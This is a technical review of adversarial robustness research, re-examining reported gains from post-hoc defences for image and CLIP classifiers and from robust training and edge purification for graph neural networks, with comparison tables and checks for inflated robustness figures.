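One of the nine defences shows how a wrapper can block an attack without fixing any mistakes. It alters each image to make the network more confident in the answer it already gives. Suppose a network gives 60% to cat and 40% to dog, and the wrapper turns this into 99.9% and 0.1%. If an attacker moves the underlying scores to 55% and 45%, the wrapped network still gives cat about 99.9%, so the attack seems to make no progress. But once the underlying score for dog passes 50%, the answer changes just as it would without the wrapper.

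Testing software can also make a defence look more robust than it is. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails, so an evaluator who attacks a robust base network and passes the results to the defended version tests it mostly on clean images. This procedure gave 60.9% robust accuracy for a defence that adds a stabilising layer to a robust network. The figure fell to 52.2%, below the base network's 53.9%, when Croce, Gowal and colleagues also passed on the perturbations that had failed against the base network.

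### Nine defences tested again

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, except for the defence marked 2/255. The base model is the same network without the defence.

| What the defence does during inference | Base model | Defended, as reported | Defended, re-measured | Running time compared with base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the network's confidence in its own answer | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% | 8× |
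| Perturbs the image to weaken wrong answers | 63.0% | 65.70% | 61.0% | 46× |
| Alters the image until transformed versions of it match | 59.4% | 63.83% | 58.4% | 407× |
| Passes features through a stabilising layer | 53.9% | 57.76% | 52.2% | 2× |
| Alters the image in ten steps, guided by a detector of attacks | 49.3% | 52.65% | 43.8% | 40× |
| Alters the image in one step, guided by a detector of attacks | 7.7% | 65.07% | 12.6% | 4× |
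| Corrects the activations in every layer (2/255) | 0.0% | 34.5% | 5.6% | 59× |
| Alters the image until the outputs for two transformed versions agree | 0.0% | 51.02% | 3.7% | 518× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 0.0% | 69.71% | 33.7% | 176× |

The 34.5% for corrected activations is the result of Croce, Gowal and colleagues' own reproduction. The designers had reported 50%.

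None of the five defences built around an already robust network improved on it, and four were weaker than the network alone, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Most of these tests used 1,000 images, so a one-point drop is about ten images. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these defences don't help than that they do harm.

The defence that raises the network's confidence had exactly the same robust accuracy as its base model, as its design implies. The 66.6% measured for both was too high because the attack saw only the predicted labels. Perturbations computed on the base network reduced both to 63.7%.

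The other four defences started from networks with little or no robustness, and all of them kept some gain. Three kept between 3.7 and 5.6 points. The generative purifier kept 33.7 points, with 86.9% clean accuracy. However, RobustBench lists an adversarially trained network of the same type, WideResNet-28-10, with 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. That is almost twice the purifier's robust accuracy, and the trained network needs no extra computation for each image.

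On a larger network, the stabilising layer raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. Its reported robust accuracy was 71.28%, but the re-test found 64.20%, below the 66.56% of the network alone. RobustBench lists the version with the layer at 93.73% clean accuracy, 1.5 points above the network alone. This trade-off might suit some users, but the designers had presented the layer as an improvement in robustness.

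### Diffusion purification

DiffPure combines two of these difficulties, randomness and a long chain of computation. *DiffAttack* reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 46.88%, on the same type of network with the same budget.

Part of the problem was the choice of attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found PGD more effective than AutoAttack against these purifiers, although AutoAttack is usually the stronger test. According to *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), purifiers look better than adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with averaging over random runs. Each defence should be judged by the lower of its two scores, because a real attacker can choose either method.

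The 46.88% figure may still be too high. *ADBM* (2024), published the year after *DiffAttack*, concludes that the adaptive evaluations of DiffPure were still insufficient. Its tests compute gradients through the whole purification process and average over many random runs. This takes so much computation that they cover only 512 images.

DiffPure still adds up to 47 points of robust accuracy to an undefended network, which has none at this budget, without retraining the classifier. But it no longer looks better than robust training. RobustBench now lists a WideResNet-28-10, trained using images generated by a diffusion model, with 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, both higher than DiffPure's. On CIFAR-10, diffusion models have so far been more useful for producing training data than for cleaning inputs.

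DiffPure may keep some of its advantage over robust networks against attacks that those networks were not trained on, such as slightly bending the image. Nie and colleagues measured a 50-point accuracy gap on such attacks, so a stronger attack would have to lower DiffPure's accuracy by that much to close it.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, the activation filter by Amini and colleagues, seemed to be a counterexample, because it has no randomness and runs no optimisation during inference. But its gains of one to three points on adversarially trained networks have since disappeared. The model tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software now give lower figures for the filtered networks:

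| Dataset and budget | Network | Without the filter | With the filter, as Amini and colleagues reported | With the filter, RobustBench tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

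Two more filtered networks in the tables are also less robust than their base models, by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on ImageNet. Bunzel's finding that a MeanSparse model leads every track must therefore be based on the earlier figures.

RobustBench aims to list the lowest known robust accuracy of each model and accepts results from outside evaluators, but its tables don't identify the attack behind the new numbers. If that attack was designed specifically for MeanSparse, the base models have not faced an equally tailored one, so MeanSparse's small deficits don't prove that the filter does harm. Either way, the results show no measurable gain from the filter.

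The figures for MixedNUTS, which averages the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, look better. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. The strongest WideResNet-70-16 in the same table, which is probably its robust half, has 75.22% and 42.66%. Compared with that network, the mixture gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. On ImageNet it gains about 2.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.1 points of robust accuracy compared with a robust Swin-L. This is the largest benefit of a post-hoc method around a robust network in these tables, though the MeanSparse figures also looked reliable before the re-test.

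### Checks for a reported robustness figure

A reader can often spot an overrated defence from the published numbers alone.

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy under a worst-case attack, because the unchanged image always lies within the budget.

ATAC, Su and Balogh's correction for CLIP, fails this check on all 13 of their datasets. When the model must match photographs to countries, its accuracy is 16.45% on clean images and 65.55% under attack. On CIFAR-100, it is 52.65% on clean images and 86.27% under attack.

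Robust accuracy also can't rise when the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allowed. Yet when Su and Balogh raised the budget from 4/255 to 127.5/255, ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets rose from 81.36% to 88.74%. At the larger budget, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle by moving every colour value to the middle of its range. A deterministic classifier gives that rectangle a single label, so its robust accuracy on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 can't be above 10%, but ATAC scored 98.25%. This supports Su and Balogh's explanation that the attack itself reveals the correct class, but it also means that PGD was far from the worst case.

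A defence should be compared with its own base model, so that robustness from training isn't attributed to the wrapper. The attack on the base model has to be strong too. One base network in the 2022 study had 65.40% robust accuracy under a weak attack and 7.7% under a better one. A wrapper can also look more effective than it is when the base model is weak. The ten-step defence guided by a detector raised robust accuracy on house numbers from 10.5% to 25.0%, even after a long attack, but ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40% on the same task without any wrapper.

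An attack designed for a defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it, since an attacker can always ignore what they know about the defence. In two of the nine original evaluations, the adaptive attack was no more effective than the ordinary one, which indicates that the adaptive attack was badly designed. It is equally suspicious if a single-step attack beats a multi-step one.

These doubts don't apply to certified results within their stated budget. The proof covers every perturbation in that budget, including those no attack has found, so a cleverer attacker can't lower the certified figure. The proof for randomised smoothing also accounts for the random noise. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues also make an exception for certified results when they warn against defences that break the RobustBench conditions.

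A certificate holds against attackers who know about the defence only if their changes stay within the certified budget. For randomised smoothing on large photographs, that budget is small, and the certificate does not cover rotations or larger changes.

### CLIP defences under adaptive attacks

Su and Balogh also designed two attacks with full knowledge of ATAC. One is meant to trigger the correction and send it in the wrong direction, and the other to keep it from switching on. They tested TTC, which perturbs the image to escape an attack, against two corresponding attacks. The table gives average accuracy over six datasets at 4/255.

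| Defence | Ordinary PGD | Attack that avoids the correction | Attack that misdirects the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.46% | 2.78% | 1.28% |
| ATAC | 76.67% | 24.25% | 7.21% |

ATAC's robust accuracy is at most 7.21%, and could be lower because a real attacker can try both methods on each image. Su and Balogh call the remaining robustness nontrivial and add that attacking ATAC takes more than four times as long as attacking TTC. That is still only about 0.65 seconds per image, which would hardly deter anyone.

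ATAC's remaining accuracy under attack is similar to that of the fine-tuned encoders in the same study. Averaged over the same six datasets, TeCoA has about 6.8% accuracy under PGD and FARE about 3.3%. ATAC has much higher clean accuracy, 57% against 33% for TeCoA and 44% for FARE. By this comparison, correcting the vectors of a frozen CLIP is the better choice, but it still fails on more than nine in ten attacked images. The fine-tuned encoders in this study are also weaker than those of Schlarmann and colleagues, who used a larger CLIP model, trained on the full ImageNet and measured about 32% accuracy under attack for both methods at the same budget.

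The adaptive comparison covers only ATAC and TTC, and most of the newer CLIP defences lack a comparable test. Both ATAC and TTC lost about nine tenths of their accuracy or more, so R-TPT's result under ordinary PGD is weak evidence of how much accuracy it would keep under an adaptive attack.

### Does the attacker need to know about the defence?

Designers of post-hoc defences often argue that real attackers rarely have full knowledge of the system. This is reasonable for a model behind an online service, where outsiders see neither the weights nor the defence around them. Testing against fully informed attackers may understate how well such a defence protects the model in practice.

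But some defences fail against attackers who know nothing about them. Perturbations computed on the base network alone reduced the accuracy of the system with the stabilising layer to below the base network's own robust accuracy. The wrapper that raises the network's confidence gave no protection against an attack that used only the predicted labels and up to 10,000 queries per image. Many people add wrappers to public models such as CLIP, so an attacker can often download the base network and compute perturbations on it.

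Protection against an uninformed attacker also depends on the attacker's goal. ATAC's accuracy fell to 35.44% under an attack that was designed without knowledge of it and aimed for a particular wrong class. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter would use this kind of attack. Undefended CLIP's accuracy in that test was only 0.21%, so ATAC still gave real protection.

Results of this kind are useful if the designers report them as accuracy against transfer attacks and test several attacks with different aims. They are not comparable with the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network, which evaluators measure assuming the attacker has the weights. A wrapper that works only while it stays secret could stop protecting the model once someone publishes or guesses its design, possibly without the operator noticing. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from testing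 the wrapper, and outside tests exposed most of the inflated figures above.

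## What do robust training and robust architectures achieve on graphs?

Attacks designed for a particular defence have removed much of the robustness first reported for graph neural networks (GNNs), including that of defences built into the architecture or training. The same happened with wrappers around image classifiers. Adversarial training has held up better. It makes some GNNs much more robust to changed edges and usually lowers clean accuracy by less than three points, although results from a 2025 attack suggest that the measured gains in robustness are too high.

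### How graphs differ from images

An attacker can only add or delete an edge, whereas it can change a pixel slightly. Graph versions of PGD therefore work with edge weights between 0 and 1, then sample real flips using each final weight as the probability of flipping that edge. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one edge, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a full flip or of several flips together. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, found many pairs of flips that each lower a network's loss alone but raise it together. A graph of 170,000 nodes also has more than 14 billion possible edges, so the widely used attack PR-BCD examines a random block of them at a time.

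As in the earlier example of papers A, B and C, a changed edge also affects nodes it doesn't touch. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that one well-chosen change can shift a prediction far away in the graph.

An attacker who changes only a graph's edges leaves each node's features intact, such as the text of a paper in a citation graph. A network that reads only those features is therefore completely robust to the attack. The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no message passing. Its clean accuracy is substantially lower than a GNN's, but it gives a useful minimum, because if a GNN under attack is less accurate than an MLP, its owner would be better off discarding the graph.

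The training graph often includes the test nodes and their genuine edges. This transductive setting distorted the early evidence on adversarial training.

### Seven defences tested again

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences for GNNs and sorted them by method. Before running any experiments, they picked seven, usually the most cited in each category. Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and ProGNN clean or relearn the graph. GRAND changes the training so that the network learns to give similar answers for several randomly altered copies of the node features. GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC change how a node combines information from its neighbours.

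The designers had mostly tested these defences with transfer attacks computed on an ordinary GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed an adaptive attack for each defence and compared it with a transfer attack. They used two citation graphs, Cora ML (2,485 papers) and Citeseer (2,110 papers), and randomly split each into training and test nodes five times. Their attacks included evasion and poisoning, and targeted either single nodes or the whole test set.

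To avoid depending on one attack budget, they plotted accuracy against the number of flipped edges. For attacks on the whole test set, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of an MLP. Suppose the MLP has 60% accuracy, and a GNN's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to 60% as the attacker flips up to 5% of the edges. If a better attack causes the same straight-line fall with only 3% of the edges, the area shrinks by 40%.

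Adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness of the defenses by about 40% on average. Robustness here is the area under the accuracy curve, so this doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 points. SVD-GCN did worst. On Cora ML, flipping 2% of the edges pushed its accuracy below 24%. Designing a first working attack took about three days for SVD-GCN and half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their designers had reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML. The researchers tuned the GCN's training settings as carefully as those of the defences, which made the GCN substantially more robust. The defences would have looked better against an untuned GCN.

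### Is there a trade-off on graphs?

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that, among the models they studied, those with higher clean accuracy were also more robust. They concluded that, unlike with images, there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness to changes in a graph's edges, but said more powerful defences might still reveal one.

That caveat is important because most of the seven defences added little or no robustness, so we can't learn from them what trade-offs robustness requires.

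Mujkanovic and colleagues also left out adversarial training, the method behind the trade-off on images, for three reasons. Adversarial training needs a clean graph, which the defender doesn't have after poisoning. An adaptive poisoning attack on it takes a lot of computation. The gains reported for it on graphs had so far come from other techniques, so they thought it needed a separate paper.

Their measure of robustness also favours accurate models. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, so if two networks lose accuracy at the same rate under attack, the one that starts higher has the larger area under its curve. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose the measure partly because it penalises defences that give up too much clean accuracy. That makes sense for ranking defences, but it means some of the correlation comes from the measure itself.

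Two small citation graphs are also a narrow basis for conclusions, since 80% of the edges in Cora ML and 74% in Citeseer join papers on the same subject. The upper bounds on robustness that attacks give are probably tighter for the GCN than for the defences, because researchers have studied attacks on GCNs for years.

Robustness certainly trades off against clean accuracy at one extreme, the MLP, which ignores the edges. The practical question is how much robustness a network can gain while still using the edges well. Gaining robustness this way may be easier on graphs than on images, because the network can rely more on each node's features, which the attacker does not change.

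### Perfect robustness by storing the graph

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, by Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, explains why the early results on adversarial training were misleading. In the transductive setting, the defender has seen the clean graph before the attack and can store a copy. Whenever the GNN receives a graph, a preprocessing step replaces it with the stored one:

f̃(manipulated graph) = f(stored clean graph)

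The attacker's changes never reach the network, so its predictions stay the same. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy for any GNN and any attack budget, and clean accuracy doesn't fall. Gosch and colleagues also proved that if f has the lowest possible error on the clean graph, then f̃ is an optimal solution to the adversarial training objective.

Nobody had submitted such a trick as a defence, but the training methods partly did the same thing. Earlier work combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a second network learns from labels predicted by a first. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, and the first network labels them using the clean graph. The second network can then learn to connect each test paper's text with the label the first network gave it before the attack.

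Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training for a GCN on Cora and found that self-training produced most of the robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the network less robust. They found the same pattern with other architectures, with a different training budget and on Citeseer.

They then trained GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give to near and distant neighbours. They used self-training and an extreme budget of 100%, meaning as many edge flips as the graph has edges. On Cora, its clean accuracy was 82.0%, and different attacks with the same budget lowered this only to between 80.6% and 81.7%. The network had learned to behave like an MLP and had memorised the labels, so this result does not show how well it would classify nodes it has never seen.

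### When a stored graph is a useful defence

Gosch and colleagues present storing the graph as a flaw in how researchers evaluate defences, but a GNN's owner could also use it as a post-hoc defence. It works with any frozen GNN, needs no training, and requires little more than storage for one graph.

Restoring a stored copy of the graph suits cases in which old edges should never change. A published paper's reference list is fixed, so a citation that appears in it years later is an error or a manipulation, and restoring the copy correctly removes it. Friendships, payments and network connections often change for legitimate reasons. Restoring an old copy would discard these changes along with malicious ones, and the GNN's answers would gradually go out of date. The method also doesn't help if the attacker altered the graph before anyone saved it.

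The method is useless on its own for new nodes, because there is no earlier record of their edges. The owner of a growing graph could still store the old part and reject changes between old nodes, so an attacker would have to use edges that touch at least one new node. Akhondzadeh and colleagues design their attack this way. It leaves edges between two training nodes unchanged, because a defender could easily restore those from memory. A fake edge between a new and an old node could still change the prediction for the old one, unless the owner has also stored the old predictions.

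### Adversarial training on unseen nodes

To rule out memorisation, Gosch and colleagues repeated their experiments in the inductive setting, where the training graph does not include the test nodes. For most graphs, they labelled 20 training nodes per class and used 10% of all nodes for testing. In each training round, they generated a new manipulated graph with a 20-step attack and trained the network on it.

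The table compares an ordinary GCN with three versions of GPRGNN. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy against an attack on the whole test set. The attacker may flip 25% of the edges at the test nodes, counting an edge that leads outside the test set as half.

| Graph | GCN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training |
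|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9% / 44.1% | 81.8% / 52.0% | 82.7% / 60.8% | 79.9% / 66.3% |
| Cora ML | 82.5% / 38.0% | 83.5% / 46.6% | 84.6% / 54.9% | 82.5% / 69.0% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% / 38.0% | 74.2% / 45.9% | 73.7% / 57.6% | 72.6% / 64.3% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% / 39.3% | 78.8% / 42.7% | 79.1% / 50.8% | 80.4% / 68.8% |

Adversarial training now adds 5.5 to 18 points over self-training alone. Self-training itself adds 8 to 12 points, even though the unlabelled nodes no longer include the test nodes. The choice of network also matters, since a GCN on Citeseer gained nothing from adversarial training beyond what self-training gave it against this attack.

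If only the total number of edge flips is limited, an attacker can concentrate them on particular nodes. On Cora ML, a limit of 5% of all edges allows 798 flips, while most nodes have fewer than three edges, so an attacker can replace all the neighbours of many nodes. Such changes may alter a node's correct class. Gosch and colleagues therefore developed LR-BCD, an attack that also limits the flips at each node to half its number of edges, rounded down. This attack is mild for nodes with few edges, because it can't change any edges at a node that has only one.

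With this limit during both training and testing, GPRGNN had higher robust accuracy at the same overall budget: 70.0% on Cora, 74.4% on Cora ML, 70.1% on Citeseer and 74.7% on Pubmed. Networks adversarially trained with the limit also kept using the graph, while those trained without it almost ignored the edges. There is no general rule for choosing the limit, and Gosch and colleagues leave the choice to experts on each application.

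They also measured certified accuracy, using randomised smoothing adapted to graphs. This method classifies 100,000 random versions of the graph, each missing about 60% of the original edges and with about 1% of all possible edges added. In a graph of 2,000 nodes, that is about 20 new edges per node. On Citeseer, smoothing lowered the clean accuracy of an ordinary GCN from 72.0% to 38.3%, but that of GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD only from 73.7% to 72.3%. With smoothing, 69.1% of this GPRGNN's predictions were correct and provably unchanged by adding any three edges, compared with 44.1% for GPRGNN with ordinary training and 1.7% for the GCN.

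This wrapper therefore reduced accuracy much less after robust training. A network that can handle so many random edges probably relies mostly on each node's own text, which fits the idea that robustness on graphs comes partly from using the graph less.

### Does clean accuracy fall?

The adversarially trained GPRGNN loses no clean accuracy compared with an ordinary GCN on any of the four graphs. Gosch and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but it combines the effects of adversarial training, a better network and self-training. Compared with the same network using only self-training, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points on Cora, 2.1 on Cora ML and 1.1 on Citeseer, and raised it by 1.3 on Pubmed. With LR-BCD as the training attack, accuracy fell by 0.2 points on Cora and 1.3 on Cora ML, did not change on Citeseer, and rose by 1.4 on Pubmed. Each figure is an average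 over only three random splits, with standard errors often above one point, so no single difference is conclusive.

A graph of about 170,000 papers from the arXiv preprint server gives clearer evidence, because clean accuracy there varies by only a few tenths of a point between runs. All its training nodes have labels, so self-training is not involved. Adversarial training lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy from 71.9% to 70.9% with LR-BCD attacks and to 70.3% with PR-BCD attacks. For APPNP, a similar network that spreads information in a fixed way, clean accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.2% with either attack.

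The networks' gains in robustness varied. They trained with a budget of 5% and were attacked with a budget of 10%. Training against LR-BCD raised APPNP's robust accuracy under that attack from 48.4% to 54.0%, but GPRGNN's only from 52.3% to 53.5%. Training against PR-BCD lowered GPRGNN's robust accuracy under PR-BCD from 50.3% to 44.4%. Gosch and colleagues also report that training GPRGNN with a budget of 10% doubled the number of flips LR-BCD needed to push its accuracy below an MLP's.

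Making a network robust also lowers clean accuracy on graphs, typically by one to three points, compared with 3.5 to 17.5 points on the standard image benchmarks. The drop may be smaller partly because self-training supplied many extra training nodes on most of the smaller graphs, much as unlabelled images reduced the drop on CIFAR-10. The size of the drop probably also depends on how much the edges contribute to clean accuracy. But when Gosch and colleagues tested GPRGNN on artificial graphs in which the edges are important, its clean accuracy barely changed, from 85.9% to 85.5%. Its robust accuracy rose only from 55.6% to 60.9%, a much smaller gain than on Cora ML or Pubmed.

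Recent papers now treat the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as an open question. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* argues that adversarial training makes one set of weights serve two conflicting aims and works well for only a narrow set of GNNs. The results for the GCN and on the arXiv graph support both points, although the conflict is mild in most of these experiments.

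### Newer results and stronger attacks

Later studies apply adversarial training to other tasks and kinds of network. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* looks at detectors that search graphs of network traffic for malicious connections.

In this 2026 study, detectors with ordinary training were highly vulnerable to structural changes, though inserting new nodes did damage only when attackers added more than 100. Detectors trained on mildly manipulated traffic consistently did better than the originals, even under much heavier manipulation. A stored graph would help little in this application, because every new period of traffic brings new connections.

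*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) studies networks in which every node can use information from every other node, not just its neighbours. In some tests on classifying whole graphs, an attacker who injected nodes and changed 2% of the edges halved the accuracy. Adversarial training made these networks substantially more robust, but it required new attacks because parts of their architecture have no usable gradient for changes to edges. Retraining may therefore require considerable research first. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) perturbs the hidden values in every layer during adversarial training, instead of the features, weights or edges, and describes several problems in adversarial training for GNNs as still open.

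The robust accuracies that Gosch and colleagues measured are probably too high, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues developed a stronger attack, EvA. Without using gradients, it scores candidate sets of edge flips by the accuracy each leaves, then repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. On a graph of Amazon computer products, flipping 1% of the edges left 77.3% accuracy under the PR-BCD attack and 72.9% under EvA, but flipping 10% narrowed the gap to about two points.

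With an attack budget of about 5%, the EvA attack pushed many ordinary and robust GNNs below the accuracy of an MLP. Soft-Median-GDC stayed more accurate than the MLP until the budget reached at least 20%. Adversarial training with EvA made networks more robust, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues say the gain was not significant. So far, stronger attacks have lowered estimates of robustness more than they have improved adversarial training.

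EvA can also weaken certified results. The proofs remain valid, but if an attacker changes more edges than they cover, fewer predictions on the altered graph may be certifiable. On Cora ML, an attack with a 5% budget lowered the certified accuracy of an adversarially trained GPRGNN below the accuracy of an MLP. The smoothed network's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so an operator who checked it on labelled nodes wouldn't notice the attack.

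## How can a manipulated graph be cleaned before a frozen GNN reads it?

A stored copy of a graph doesn't help with new nodes, so a purifier has to evaluate their edges using the graph itself. Simple purifiers apply a fixed rule, while learned ones must first be trained on a clean graph.

Attackers mostly add edges. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 700 added edges for every deleted one after a PR-BCD attack on the arXiv citation graph. Most purifiers therefore only delete or weaken edges.

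### Fixed rules

Jaccard-GCN filters a graph by deleting edges between nodes whose features have a low Jaccard similarity. For two papers, this is the number of words both use divided by the number at least one uses. Suppose paper A uses 20 words from the dataset's dictionary and paper C uses 18. If they share no words, their similarity is 0 and the filter deletes the citation between them. If they share one word, their similarity is 1/37, or about 0.027, and the filter keeps the citation at a common threshold of 0.01.

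At this threshold, the filter deletes only citations between papers that share no words, unless the two papers use more than 100 words between them. An attacker who knows the rule can look for a paper on the wrong subject that shares one word with the target, which helps explain why adaptive attacks defeated this filter so easily. A higher threshold would catch more fake edges but also delete more real ones.

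SVD-GCN ignores the features and looks at the whole pattern of edges. It treats the graph as a table A with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes, and uses singular value decomposition to write this table as a sum of simpler patterns:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The weights σ are in descending order. The first patterns usually describe broad structure, such as groups of papers that cite each other, while an isolated odd edge contributes mostly to later ones. SVD-GCN keeps only the first few patterns because attacks tend to affect the later ones.

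Unusual genuine edges also contribute to the later patterns, so the method loses them too. It also needs a lot of memory, because the shortened sum gives a value for every pair of nodes, linked or not. For the arXiv graph's 169,343 nodes, these values would take about 115 gigabytes at four bytes each, and SVD-GCN ran out of memory on that graph with an 80-gigabyte GPU.

### Detectors trained to recognise fake edges

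GOOD-AT learns from examples which edges to delete. It attacks an already trained GCN with PGD to produce fake edges, then trains 20 small networks to tell these from genuine ones. Each network takes as input the features of an edge's two nodes and the GCN's output scores for them. At inference, GOOD-AT deletes every edge that any of the 20 networks flags as fake.

This rule catches more fake edges than a single detector would, but it also deletes more genuine ones. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine edges, and their mistakes were independent, together they would delete 18%. Detectors trained on similar attacks probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure should be lower.

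An earlier detector, *EDoG* (2022), reached an AUC of 0.8 without knowing the type of attack, so it ranked a random fake edge as more suspicious than a random genuine one about 80% of the time. A filter this accurate still has to delete many genuine edges to remove most of the fake ones.

### GPR-GAE: training on random damage

GPR-GAE, the purifier from *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, by Lee and Park, learns without any attack, class labels or information from the classifier. It trains on a clean graph that its designers damage at random in three steps:

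1. Add random fake edges, 1.5 times as many as the graph has genuine ones.
2. Remove 20% of the genuine edges and 20% of the fake ones.
3. Give each remaining edge a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.

If the clean graph has 5,000 edges, the first step adds 7,500 fake ones. After the second step, 4,000 genuine and 6,000 fake edges remain, so most of what the purifier sees is false. It draws new damage in every training round and has to estimate, for each genuine or added edge, the probability that it belongs to the clean graph. If p is this probability, the published loss is

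L = average of log(1 − p) over genuine edges + average of log(p) over fake edges + 0.2 · symmetry term

Minimising the loss pushes p towards 1 for genuine edges and towards 0 for fake ones. The symmetry term penalises different predictions for the edge from A to C and the edge from C to A. The published loss may contain a misprint, because it pushes hardest on the edges that the model already gets right. The usual loss for such a task, with −log(p) for genuine edges and −log(1 − p) for fake ones, pushes hardest on the edges that the model gets most wrong.

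An ordinary GNN would be bad at telling fake edges from real ones, because message passing makes the two nodes joined by a fake edge look more alike. In the three-paper example, one step on the clean graph gives A the value 0.5 and C the value −2. After the attacker links them, the values are −0.41 and −1. The gap shrinks from 2.5 to about 0.6, which makes the fake citation seem more plausible.

GPR-GAE avoids part of this problem by describing each node in eight ways. The first is a transformed version of the node's own features, and the other seven combine information from nodes up to one, two and so on to seven steps away. Each combination has its own learned weights, which can be negative, so it can suppress the immediate neighbours and emphasise nodes two steps away. When Lee and Park replaced these combinations with a two-layer GCN, the purifier did poorly under attack.

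At inference, the purifier scores the edges and moves each edge's weight towards its score:

new weight = old weight + α · (score − old weight)

Suppose α is 0.5 and a fake edge starts with weight 1. If the purifier scores it at 0.2, its weight falls to 0.6. The fake edge then distorts the descriptions of its two nodes less, so the next score might be 0.1, which would lower the weight to 0.35. The process stops when the total change in a round is at most a thousandth of the size of the current weights, or after five rounds. In practice, Lee and Park set α to 1, so each round replaces the weights with the latest scores. The GNN receives the final weights without rounding them to 0 or 1.

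Lee and Park proved that the weights converge if the purifier always brings two nearby graphs closer together. They checked this condition on 100 random pairs of damaged test graphs per dataset, and the outputs were at most 0.46 times as far apart as the inputs. These pairs contained random edges, not edges chosen by an attacker. Even when the weights converge, the resulting graph can differ from the clean one.

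### What GPR-GAE achieves

The table shows the accuracy of a GCN on Cora in the inductive setting. The attacker uses PR-BCD with full knowledge of the system, including the purifier. As in the earlier experiments on adversarial training, the budget is a share of the edges at the test nodes.

| GCN | Clean | Budget 10% | Budget 25% | Budget 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.4% | 60.1% | 46.9% | 29.3% |
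| Self-training | 82.5% | 65.0% | 52.7% | 37.2% |
| Self-training and adversarial training | 80.3% | 64.0% | 51.7% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary training, with GPR-GAE | 79.4% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 61.3% |
| Self-training, with GPR-GAE | 81.6% | 77.3% | 69.0% | 60.8% |

At the largest budget, the purifier more than doubles the GCN's accuracy, and it has no measurable effect on clean accuracy. The adversarially trained GCN is a weak baseline, since it did slightly worse than self-training alone. The best adversarially trained network in the study, a GPRGNN, reached 48.5% accuracy at the largest budget, about 13 points below the purified GCN. The comparison doesn't include an MLP, so it is unclear how much of the purified GCN's remaining accuracy comes from the graph.

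Lee and Park used transfer attacks to compare GPR-GAE with the simpler purifiers. They computed the attacks on an undefended GCN, with budgets of 25% and 50%. The simpler purifiers delete edges outright, which leaves an attacker without usable gradients, so each would need its own adaptive attack.

| Graph | Attack budget | No defence | Jaccard filter | Low-rank approximation | GOOD-AT | GPR-GAE |
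|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | None (clean) | 71.5% | 69.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| Citeseer | 25% | 40.0% | 50.4% | 59.8% | 60.8% | 68.7% |
| Citeseer | 50% | 25.3% | 40.6% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Pubmed | None (clean) | 75.1% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 73.0% | 75.1% |
| Pubmed | 25% | 37.1% | 46.4% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 73.5% |
| Pubmed | 50% | 24.1% | 36.0% | 61.4% | 68.9% | 72.0% |
| arXiv | None (clean) | 70.8% | 67.6% | Out of memory | Out of memory | 69.1% |
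| arXiv | 25% | 43.1% | 43.9% | Out of memory | Out of memory | 49.2% |
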